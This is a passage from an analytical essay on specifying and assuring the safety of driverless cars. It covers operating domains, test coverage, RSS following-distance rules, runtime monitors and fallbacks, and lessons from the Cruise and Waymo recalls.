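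### What a good average can hide

Koopman argues that a car can have a lower crash rate than human drivers and still not be acceptably safe, partly because it may drive negligently. A person who drives through a red light and injures someone cannot defend themselves by pointing to 20 years without a crash, because the law judges what they did on that occasion. Koopman thinks the same duty of care should apply to a computer driver. Otherwise, a company could leave a known dangerous behaviour in its software as long as the overall statistics stayed good.

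The other part concerns who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. If driverless cars cut occupant deaths to 40 but raised pedestrian deaths to 30, total deaths would fall by 30% while pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%. The pedestrians would have gained nothing, and many would never have chosen to ride in such a car.

The main reply is that people also die when deployment is delayed. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that deploying cars early, when they are slightly safer than human drivers, would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place, since a company can usually correct the fault or restrict where its cars drive without withdrawing the whole fleet.

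Regulators can assess negligence using a standard of behaviour alongside the statistics. The British department expects its principles to help ministers judge individual collisions after deployment and decide on sanctions. A fleet with an excellent crash rate could then still face action over one dangerous manoeuvre. This seems the better approach, particularly because every car with the same software may repeat the mistake.

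Whether autonomous vehicles shift risk from some road users to others is partly a question of evidence, and Waymo's results so far are reassuring. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The draft British principles rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and 85% of those who answered a question about including a fairness principle supported one.

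Smaller groups are harder to protect in this way. Respondents to the British call for evidence worried that perception software might fail to recognise wheelchair users, children or people with guide dogs, and crash reports seldom record whether the people involved belonged to these groups. Even if they did, the numbers would be small. If human drivers injured one wheelchair user in every 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without such an injury to show it was no worse. For these groups, regulators will probably have to rely on staged tests and requirements for the perception software.

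## Operating limits and foreseeable uncertainty

A staged test covers only the conditions it reproduces, so a requirement has to state the conditions in which it applies. The perception requirement in the braking example, for instance, applied "in daylight on dry, level roads, at speeds up to 50 km/h". For a whole car, the conditions in which its developers designed it to work are called the operational design domain (ODD). In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out that an ODD describes where a system may operate but not what it must do there. To fill this gap, they propose 21 behaviours that a system should demonstrate.

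### The braking example on a wet road

On a dry road, the car in the example stops from 50 km/h in 23 metres. Suppose a wet road cuts its braking from 6 to 4 metres per second every second. The stopping distance becomes

*d* = (13.9 × 0.5) + (13.9²/8) ≈ 6.9 + 24.1 = 31 metres.

If perception still reports the pedestrian at 23 metres, the car will hit them at about 29 km/h.

The developers can require perception to report pedestrians at 31 metres, have the car slow down on wet roads, or exclude wet roads from the ODD. Slowing down would mean a maximum wet-road speed of 11.7 metres per second, or about 42 km/h, found by solving 0.5*v* + *v*²/8 = 23. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows for this option by including temporary reductions in maximum speed because of the road surface in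 its definition of a "control strategy".

Slowing down on wet roads and excluding them both depend on the car identifying a wet road early enough. Slowing gently from 50 to 42 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about a second and 14 metres of road. A car that starts to slow only when it reaches the wet stretch will be unable to stop in time during that second.

### Standards for describing the conditions

ISO (2023) provides the main standard for writing an ODD, ISO 34503. It sorts the attributes into three groups:

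- scenery, such as road types, junctions, lane markings and the road surface;
- environmental conditions, such as rain, wind, dust, lighting and data connections;
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself.

The standard calls for objective boundaries, so an ODD should limit rain to a specific number of millimetres per hour instead of allowing "light rain". The British Standards Institution's *PAS 1883:2025* gives guidance on applying the standard, with further examples.

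Developers also have to decide how to treat conditions that the ODD does not mention. In April 2025, the industry standards association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD has a restrictive mode, which excludes anything unlisted, and a permissive mode, which includes it. If an ODD lists rain and snow but not hail, a car may drive in hail only under the permissive mode. The restrictive mode seems the better default, because the permissive one commits the developer to conditions that nobody has considered. But to obey a restrictive ODD fully, a car must be able to recognise unlisted conditions, which is much harder than checking a list.

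ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the car will operate. The target domain is often larger. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in it, and therefore wants the car to have a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves the ODD.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

The original text of the EU regulation lists conditions that the car must recognise, including rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the category of road. The car must detect when a condition no longer holds and be able to anticipate leaving its operational design domain (ODD). The list includes rain but not the wetness of the road, although a road stays wet after the rain stops. An authority could still ask about the road surface because the list isn't exhaustive, but a developer who checked only the listed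 items could overlook a wet road, which affects braking.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through the detection step for automated trucks that travel between depots. The truck has to classify each condition correctly, compare the result with what its operational design domain (ODD) permits, and manoeuvre to a safe state if the condition is not permitted. If it mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it will carry on even though it makes the comparison correctly. The paper suggests tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall, so that the developer can tell during operation whether the safety argument still holds.

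A car's on-board sensors cannot measure every attribute of its operating conditions. A report for CEDR, the association of European road authorities, proposes that roadside sensors and other outside sources supply the missing values. For example, a weather station could warn of ice beyond the next bend. Earlier information gives the car more ways to respond, including taking another route.

A learned component may also have different limits from the car. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the training data as an approximation of the operational design domain (ODD) that covers some of it poorly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A European sign half covered by stickers is inside it, but the training data may contain nothing similar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical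 Machine Learning* (2026) finds that some monitors check conditions such as weather, while others check whether the input resembles the training data, and that the limits they check do not always match. A car therefore probably needs both kinds of monitor.

Researchers are also trying general-purpose AI models for this task. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses models that handle both images and text to recognise conditions from the ISO list without task-specific training. This could help with attributes that have no dedicated detector, but each attribute would still need a measured miss rate. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring, so a developer can follow it and still clearly describe limits that the car cannot detect.

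### Testing combinations of conditions

Suppose an operational design domain (ODD) has ten attributes with five values each. This gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one minute per test, a single car would need almost 19 years to try each combination once. A large simulation could test them all, but each additional five-value attribute multiplies the total by five, so 20 attributes would give about 95 trillion combinations.

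Pairwise testing uses a much smaller set of tests, in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 combinations, one for each pair. Covering a single pair takes at least 25 tests. Covering all 45 pairs takes somewhat more, but a few dozen are enough.

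A test set that covers every pair of attribute values will include heavy rain at night, if rain and light are two of the attributes. It may well leave out a wet road with low sun and a pedestrian in dark clothing, because that combines three values. Ten attributes with five values each have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 45 tests can cover at most 5,400 of them, or 36%. Covering them all takes at least 125 tests and probably a few hundred, which is still practical in simulation. A developer who can simulate the car realistically therefore has little reason to test only pairs.

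Covering more combinations does not solve some other problems:

- Five values represent a continuous quantity. Tests at 10 and 20 millimetres of rain an hour may miss a fault that appears only at around 14.
- A single run of each combination will usually miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs.
- Fixed conditions leave out changes, such as driving out of a dark tunnel into bright sun.

Some combinations of operating conditions are impossible, such as heavy snow at 25°C, and testers have to remove them without losing the possible pairs they contain. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a University of Warwick department's proposal for UN guidance, draws attention to such dependencies, which can exist between particular values as well as between whole attributes. ISO requires developers to check how much of the operational design domain (ODD) their test scenarios cover.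 This shows what they have tested, but the pass rate they need is a separate requirement.

### Three forms of robustness requirement

Engineers call a system robust if it still meets its requirements when conditions vary. They can state robustness in at least three ways, each needing different evidence. Let *w* stand for everything outside the developer's control in one encounter, such as road grip, and let *R*(*w*) mean that the car meets its requirement under *w*.

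**For every disturbance in a set.** *R*(*w*) holds for every *w* in *W*, meaning that the car meets the requirement whatever happens within the stated limits. Robustness of a neural network to small changes in an image has this form. The evidence has to be a proof or a calculation of the worst case, because tests can find a violation but cannot normally rule one out. In the braking example, the worst case is easy to find. If the car's deceleration can be anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², the stopping distance is longest at 4 m/s², so one calculation covers the whole range.

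A requirement can hold **with at least a stated probability**, P(*R*(*w*)) ≥ 1 − *δ*, which means the car fails it in at most a fraction *δ* of encounters. The evidence is a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, or a well-supported estimate of how often each occurs. If *δ* is 1%, about 300 independent encounters without a failure give 95% confidence. A pairwise test set cannot serve as this sample because testers choose it to spread across the conditions, so rare conditions appear far more often than on the road.

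The requirement can be that P(*R*(*w*)) ≥ 1 − *δ* **for every probability distribution** P in a set *D*. The car then has to meet the requirement often enough in each of the cities or seasons it might face, even if nobody knows which it will be. The evidence has to include data showing that *D* is wide enough and a calculation for the least favourable distribution in it.

The wet-road example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the car must stop within 23 metres in at least 99% of encounters, a requirement far too lenient for a real car but one that keeps the arithmetic simple. The car drives at 50 km/h on dry roads and slows to 42 km/h when it detects a wet road. It fails to stop in time only when the road is wet and the detector misses this, so the failure rate is the share of encounters on wet roads multiplied by the detector's miss rate.

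If 10% of encounters happen on wet roads, the second form allows the detector to miss one wet road in 10. But if the company moves the car to a city where the share is 30%, the car fails in 3% of encounters, three times the limit. Under the third form, with a share anywhere from 10% to 30%, the detector may miss only one wet road in 30. If the set includes any share up to 100%, it may miss only one in 100. The first form allows no misses, so unless the developers can prove that the detector never fails, the car has to drive at 42 km/h even on dry roads.

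The third form seems most suitable for weather and traffic, which vary from place to place in ways developers can measure. The first suits software whose behaviour engineers can prove, and quantities with physical limits. In each case, somebody has to choose the set, and a narrower set makes the requirement easier to meet.

### Assumptions about other road users

People are harder to put limits on than roads, because they decide what to do and sometimes break the rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), deals with this by assuming a worst case within stated bounds. Its best-known rule gives the distance that a car must keep from a vehicle in front:

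*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the vehicle in front. The car behind takes up to *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the vehicle in front. The first two terms give the distance the car travels before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the vehicle in front needs to stop.

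*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rule has to include a response time because no real controller could comply without one. The formula assumes that the car accelerates during that time, which is the worst thing it could do. The rule has the first form of robustness requirement, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that a car following the rule will not hit the vehicle in front as long as the assumptions hold.

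Two cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), one behind the other. The rear car responds within half a second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The table shows how the distance it must keep depends on how hard it assumes the front car brakes.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Required distance | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 19 m | 0.7 s |
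| 8 m/s² | 35 m | 1.3 s |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1.6 s |
| Stops instantly, as if it hit a wall | 83 m | 3.0 s |

German learner drivers use a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h, so the 19-metre gap is short even by human standards. If the car in front braked at 10 m/s² when the developer had assumed 6 m/s², the car behind could hit it with a speed difference of about 48 km/h. A car that kept an 83-metre gap would be safe even if the car in front stopped instantly, but in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap and the car would have to keep dropping back.

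The assumptions also change with the weather. Suppose rain reduces the braking of both cars by a third, from 6 to 4 m/s² for the car behind and from 8 to 5.3 m/s² for the one in front. The required distance rises from 35 to 45 metres, so a car that was correctly keeping 35 metres is now ten metres too close. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, a Fraunhofer article, studies this situation and proposes that the car check whether it could still avoid a collision if the vehicle in front braked hard, and how long it needs to restore a safe distance. If either result is beyond a set threshold, the car should stop driving normally and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

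### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846, a standard from April 2022, applies the same idea to more situations, including junctions, pedestrians crossing and road users hidden behind a bus or a hill. An overview from IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each situation, the standard lists the quantities a developer must make assumptions about, such as the greatest speed of a pedestrian or the hardest braking of a car in front. The overview gives these bounds as symbols, without values.

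The values are hard to choose. The working group reviewed 30 documents and found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second for pedestrians at crossings. It also found a maximum of 4.6 for one set of jaywalkers and 12.4 for running pedestrians, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter ever recorded.

The car in the braking example takes 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road. In that time, a pedestrian moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 4 metres, one at 4.6 covers 13, and one at 12.4 covers 35. A car designed for the highest speed would have to allow for anyone within 35 metres of its path getting in front of it before it could stop, and it would hardly move on a busy street. Designing for 1.5 metres per second would let the car make normal progress but would not allow for a child running after a ball. Jack Weast of Intel, who chaired the group, told Fierce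 Electronics that perfect safety would mean driving at 5 mph or slower, or not driving at all (*New safety standard governs self-driving cars*).

Developers can assume different speeds in different places, such as near a school and beside a motorway, instead of using a fixed number. The working group's later guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose and validate values and how to update them as a situation develops. An amendment published in May 2026 adds more situations and road users. But according to IEEE's *WG*, the group's web page, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car may use the right top speed for pedestrians but fail to detect one.

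### Who should choose the limits

Much of this choice currently rests with industry. The IEEE ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. The EU regulation has the manufacturer set the ODD's boundaries. The UN's draft technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD but sets no numerical performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that authorities would audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

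It makes sense for a company to choose its own ODD, because it knows what its system can do, but public authorities should set at least the minimum bounds assumed for other people's behaviour. Under RSS, a car is responsible for avoiding a crash only while others stay within these bounds, so whoever sets them also decides which crashes count as the car's fault. A company that assumes the car in front will brake gently gets a smoother and faster service, while some of the added risk falls on people in other cars. Germany has already set one of these bounds, by allowing developers to assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

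Authorities have less data than the companies, and driving habits differ between countries, so a long list of fixed limits could soon be wrong. Authorities could instead specify how rarely real behaviour may exceed a limit, for example in no more than one hard stop in 100,000, and require companies to justify their limits with recordings from the roads where they operate. The public could then see how much behaviour the limits leave out, which is unclear from the phrase "reasonably foreseeable".

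Developers can also make compliance easier by narrowing the ODD. According to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025), the ODD limits the scope of both the safety case and the testing. If a developer cuts two of the ten attributes above from five values to three, the 9.8 million combinations fall to 3.5 million. This is often sensible, and a company that starts with dry roads in daylight is probably being careful. That limit is less reasonable in a city where it rains every few days, because the cars will often leave the ODD, and each exit carries some risk of its own. Comparing the ODD with the target domain exposes this mismatch. ISO suggests that a city council could write its own ODD when it buys a driverless service, which would stop the supplier from choosing only the easy conditions.

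Some exclusions from an operational design domain (ODD) don't change what the car will encounter. A company can keep its cars off motorways, but it can't stop children from running into the road. If its ODD excluded running pedestrians, its cars would still meet them, even though they hadn't been tested for this hazard. For each exclusion, an assessor could ask how the car will avoid the condition or detect it early enough to respond, and reject the exclusion if the company has no answer. The company could also be required to report how often its cars leave the ODD, such as how often they drive on wet roads if it has excluded those.

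## Conditions that nobody anticipated

A requirement usually starts from a condition, such as "on dry roads" or "when a pedestrian is in the car's path", but nobody can name a condition that nobody has thought of. For such conditions, Topcu and colleagues suggest requiring autonomous systems to "take corrective actions in response to unforeseen changes that endanger safety".

The main way to handle unanticipated conditions is to specify what the system does when an assumption fails, without listing the possible causes. Developers cannot list everything that might make a road slippery, from spilt diesel to a burst crate of fruit. But in the braking example, they have already specified that the brakes decelerate the car at 6 m/s² on the assumption that the road is dry. Anything that makes the road slippery breaks that assumption, so a requirement for what the car does when the assumption fails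 also covers causes that nobody foresaw.

### A requirement on the response

Such a requirement might read:

*When a listed assumption stops holding, the car shall detect this within* t *seconds. Within* T *seconds of the failure, it shall reach a minimal risk condition or a reduced mode of driving that is safe without the assumption.*

Developers can derive both times from the safety goal. Suppose again that the car meets a pedestrian in its path once in every ten hours, and that the goal allows one collision from this cause in ten million hours. Once in every thousand hours, something unforeseen cuts the car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s². To be cautious, assume that the car hits anyone it meets before it has responded. The number of collisions per hour is then

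(1/1,000) × (*T*/3,600) × (1/10) = *T*/36,000,000.

This must not exceed one in ten million, so *T* can be at most 3.6 seconds. The table shows how a car travelling at 50 km/h could use that time.

| Step | Stop completely | Slow to 42 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the response | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Brakes take effect | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Change speed | 3.5 s, at 4 m/s² | 1.1 s, at 2 m/s² |
| Total | 4.0 s | 1.6 s |
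| Time left for detection | None | 2.0 s |

A complete stop takes too long even if the car detects the problem at once, because the fallback relies on the same weakened brakes. Slowing to 42 km/h is enough, since the car can then stop within 23 metres by braking at 4 m/s², and slowing only that far leaves two seconds for detection.

Two seconds may still be too short to measure grip. A car moving at a steady speed barely uses its brakes, so it gets little information about how well they would work. If developers cannot find a way to measure grip that quickly, they will know before any road test that the car cannot meet the requirement, and they will have to lower its normal speed.

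This approach replaces a list of conditions with a much shorter list of assumptions, most of which developers write down when they divide the safety goal among components. But this list can also be incomplete. For example, if nobody notices that the design assumes there is never a person under the car, no monitor will check for one.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, deals with hazards in cars whose parts all work as designed. It attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies", which include insufficient specification and poor performance. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

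| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They can reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios only by finding them through testing and driving. The ISO draft had a separate clause for evaluating unknown hazardous scenarios, because a developer can judge the remaining risk from known scenarios one by one but has to estimate the risk from unknown ones as a whole.

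The Cruise accident was apparently an unknown hazardous scenario. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the outside investigators found no hardware or software failure. Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman concludes that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

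### Estimating how much is still unknown

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose a developer has sorted 100,000 encounters into types, and 40 of the types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

40/100,000 = 0.04%.

If one of the 100,000 encounters is removed at random, the chance that its type doesn't appear among the rest is 40 in 100,000, because only 40 encounters were of a type that occurred once. The next encounter should have about the same chance of being a new type, if it comes from the same roads and traffic.

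A rate of 0.04% is one new type in every 2,500 encounters. If a car has ten encounters an hour, it will meet a new type about every 250 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would initially meet about 40 a day.

The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides conditions into types. If "pedestrian crossing" is a single type, few types will appear only once, and the estimated chance of meeting a new type will be tiny. If the developer separates pedestrians by age, clothing and direction, the estimate will be much larger, although the road is the same. An authority that asks for this estimate should therefore set the types itself or at least approve them in advance.

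Most new situations are harmless, so the developer also needs to know how often a new one is hazardous. If none of the 100,000 encounters was hazardous, the calculation used for accident-free mileage gives an upper limit of three hazardous encounters per 100,000, with 95% confidence. At ten encounters an hour, a hazardous one could still occur as often as every 3,300 hours.

Some hazards are very rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from the recalled fault could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that range is right, a company that tested for five million miles would have had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the fault at least once. Test driving helps estimate how many surprises remain, but it will miss many of the worst ones.

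### Monitors and backup controllers

The Simplex architecture, a common design for handling unanticipated conditions, uses two controllers. One is capable but unverified, usually contains learned components, and normally controls the system. A runtime monitor watches it and switches to a simpler, verified controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Zheng and colleagues recommend this design for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. The standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar design for bounding the behaviour of aircraft functions too complex to verify by conventional means.

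The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the backup controller simply brakes, and engineers have verified that it achieves at least 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. At 50 km/h, the worst case is

- 1.4 metres travelled before the next check;
- 4.2 metres travelled before the brakes take effect;
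- 24.8 metres travelled while braking.

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when an obstacle is about 30 metres away, whatever the main controller is doing. Engineers can then prove that the car will stop in time by verifying only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

The proof assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's correct location. If both controllers use the same perception software and it misses a pedestrian, neither will brake. The design works better for a drone that must stay inside a boundary, because the monitor can check the drone's position with fairly simple instruments. For a car, the backup needs a separate way to detect obstacles, such as radar that doesn't classify them. Zheng and colleagues also want perception components to report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a guess as fact.

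A monitor also cannot determine the right response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The monitor can detect this, but somebody has to decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They consider the correct fallback difficult to identify and to verify.

### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

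Some monitors check whether an image resembles the training data. Their main weakness is false alarms, and reducing these means accepting more unfamiliar images. ODIN, an influential detector that Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, was tested on small photographs. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones in one test. A simpler method, based on the network's own confidence, wrongly accepted 34.7% at the same setting.

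If a detector for a driverless car did as well as ODIN, with each encounter counted as one image, it would catch about 38 of the 40 new encounters among the 100,000 in the example above. It would also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 130 would be real. If the car stopped at every alarm, it would stop unnecessarily in one encounter in 20, and some of those stops would cause rear-end collisions. Reducing the false alarms to about 40 would mean accepting 99.96% of familiar encounters, and at that setting the detector would miss many more of the new ones.

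Results like ODIN's also depend on which unfamiliar images the testers choose. The ones in its test came from a different collection of photographs. A stop sign half covered by stickers looks much more like the training data, so it is probably harder to detect as unfamiliar.

Any detector accepts some set of images as familiar. If a new kind of image falls entirely within that set, the detector will never raise an alarm for it. More training data cannot rule this out, because the data contain no examples of the new kind. A developer can therefore guarantee a detection rate only for stated kinds of unfamiliar input, and so still has to list conditions in advance, which the developer was trying to avoid.

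A requirement to "detect unfamiliar inputs" is a poor basis for safety. Monitors that check physical consequences, such as whether the car slows as commanded, seem more dependable because they work without identifying the cause of a problem. Monitors that check images are still useful as an extra warning, particularly if an alarm makes the car slow slightly rather than stop.

### The Cruise fallback

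A fallback needs requirements as detailed as those for normal driving, because the car uses it when something has already gone wrong. After a collision, the Cruise taxi's software chose between staying where it was and pulling out of traffic, based on features such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In October 2023 it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the pedestrian it had hit.

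The software lost track of the pedestrian about two seconds before the taxi hit her, although it recognised her intermittently until 0.3 seconds before the impact. After the impact, one camera continuously showed her feet and lower legs, but the software didn't identify them as a person. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving.

The missing requirement could be:

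*After any collision that may have involved a person, the car shall stay still until someone has confirmed the position of everyone nearby and that it is safe to move.*

Koopman thinks that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. This requirement doesn't depend on the type of impact, so the misclassification would not have mattered. The drawback is that a car may block a lane for several minutes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced Cruise's design. Still, a blocked lane is minor compared with the injuries that moving can cause. The developer needs to write a specific exception for cases where the car is in danger where it has stopped, such as on a railway crossing.

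The way the taxi eventually stopped supports specifying the response. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and a wheel began to spin. About two seconds later, the wheel slip caused the software to enter a degraded mode, and the taxi stopped three seconds after that. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet instead of 20. The software had detected that the car wasn't moving as it should, even though it hadn't recognised that a pedestrian was trapped. However, the response was much too slow. The investigators' report described it as an "immediate stop", although the mode was designed to slow the car gradually. A requirement with a value for *T* would have exposed that difference in testing.

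Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The company reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October accident, but its recall report does not give the new rule. An authority would need that rule to judge how the car would respond to a different collision.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the cars entered the zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

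Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

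On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide and later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

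A closed lane is hardly an unforeseen condition, although a particular layout of cones may be. One requirement was wrong, because it ranked other hazards above staying out of a construction zone. The cars also lacked an adequate requirement for what to do after entering a zone by mistake, since the recall describes them as driving through "at speed". A better version might be:

*The car shall not enter a lane that signs, cones or emergency vehicles may have closed, unless this is the only way to avoid a collision. If it enters one, it shall slow to 20 km/h within eight seconds and ask for remote assistance.*

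The second sentence matters because the car will sometimes fail to recognise a closure in time. At 100 km/h it covers 28 metres every second, and workers in a closed lane do not expect traffic. The word "may" also matters because it requires the car to act on a suspicion, but it can't be tested without a threshold. If a single stray cone counted as a possible closure, cars would change lanes or brake unnecessarily.

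The police slowdown needed another requirement. A human driver who sees patrol cars spread across the road understands that nobody may pass, even if a gap remains. A developer could require that a driverless car not overtake an emergency vehicle that is holding back traffic, and define "holding back" by the emergency vehicle's lights, position and speed.

### Other faults in the fallback

Three more Waymo recalls involved software that responded incorrectly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic.

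| Situation | What the car did | A requirement that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit | Detected the water and slowed, but drove on | Stop before water that may be too deep to cross |
| School bus with its red lights flashing | Stopped or began to stop, then set off too early | Stay stopped until the lights are off and the stop arm is in |
| Officer directing traffic | Followed the officer's directions, but something then blocked the officer from view | Keep to the last instruction until a new one replaces it |

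The flood is the clearest case of a faulty response requirement. The car had detected that the water might be impassable, so a better detector would not have helped. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain while the company worked on a permanent remedy.

In both the officer's case and the Cruise pedestrian's, the car stopped detecting a person who was still there. A general requirement could state that when a person near the car disappears from its sensors, the car shall act as if the person were still present until its sensors confirm that the space is empty. This would sometimes make cars wait unnecessarily, so the developer would need to set a distance and a time limit.

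### Degrading by degrees

Stopping is not always the safest response. A stationary car on a freeway may be hit from behind, so a car that loses one sensor may do better to continue slowly to the next exit. A developer therefore needs to specify which requirements the car may relax, and by how much.

RELAX, a requirements language that Whittle and colleagues introduced in 2009, was designed for systems that may meet conditions their engineers did not anticipate. Engineers mark each requirement as fixed or open to relaxation. They write the relaxable requirements with phrases such as "as close as possible to" or "as many as possible", and record which uncertainties might make relaxation necessary and what the system can monitor. For a driverless car, "stop before reaching a pedestrian" would be fixed, while "travel as close as possible to 50 km/h" could be relaxed. In unexpected fog, the car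 could slow to 20 km/h and still comply with both.

The phrase "as close as possible" doesn't specify how close is enough, so RELAX gives such a requirement a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. Verification still needs a minimum, because otherwise someone could argue that a car crawling along a motorway at 5 km/h was as close to 50 km/h as it could get. A practical requirement might set a lower limit of 40 km/h on motorways and require the car to leave at the next exit, or stop on the shoulder, if it cannot safely maintain that speed.

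More recently, researchers have tried to choose the reduced behaviour automatically. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, tested a method called SAVE on a simulated autonomous ship. They described each situation by the number of nearby vessels of two types and the shortest time to a collision. They used test data to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. During operation, SAVE updates these probabilities and checks whether the ship still meets its safety requirements. If it doesn't, SAVE finds the most dangerous situation, treats it as one the ship must not continue through, and repeats the check. In the simulation, the ship made an emergency stop when a dangerous situation arose.

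Vázquez and colleagues randomly altered the probabilities in 20 variants to represent changes such as faster vessels. A ship with a fixed controller violated its requirements in all 20. SAVE avoided violations in 14. In the other six, it could not find a safe controller within the limit of four excluded situations.

However, the requirements were very loose. One was that the chance of a near-catastrophic close approach within the next 50 situations be below 95%. A ship with a 5.8% chance in each situation would meet that requirement, since 1 − 0.942⁵⁰ is just under 95%. The other allowed up to a 99% chance of having too little time to react. These values may be adequate to demonstrate the method, but no operator would accept them for a real ship, and the results don't show how often SAVE would succeed with a strict limit.

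SAVE also covers only part of the problem of unanticipated conditions. The ship's situations were all on the original list, and only how often one led to another changed. If the ship met something its sensors could not classify, such as a drifting container, SAVE would have no situation to assign it to. SAVE's guarantee also depends on the updated probabilities, which may take many observations to become accurate.

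### Assurance after deployment

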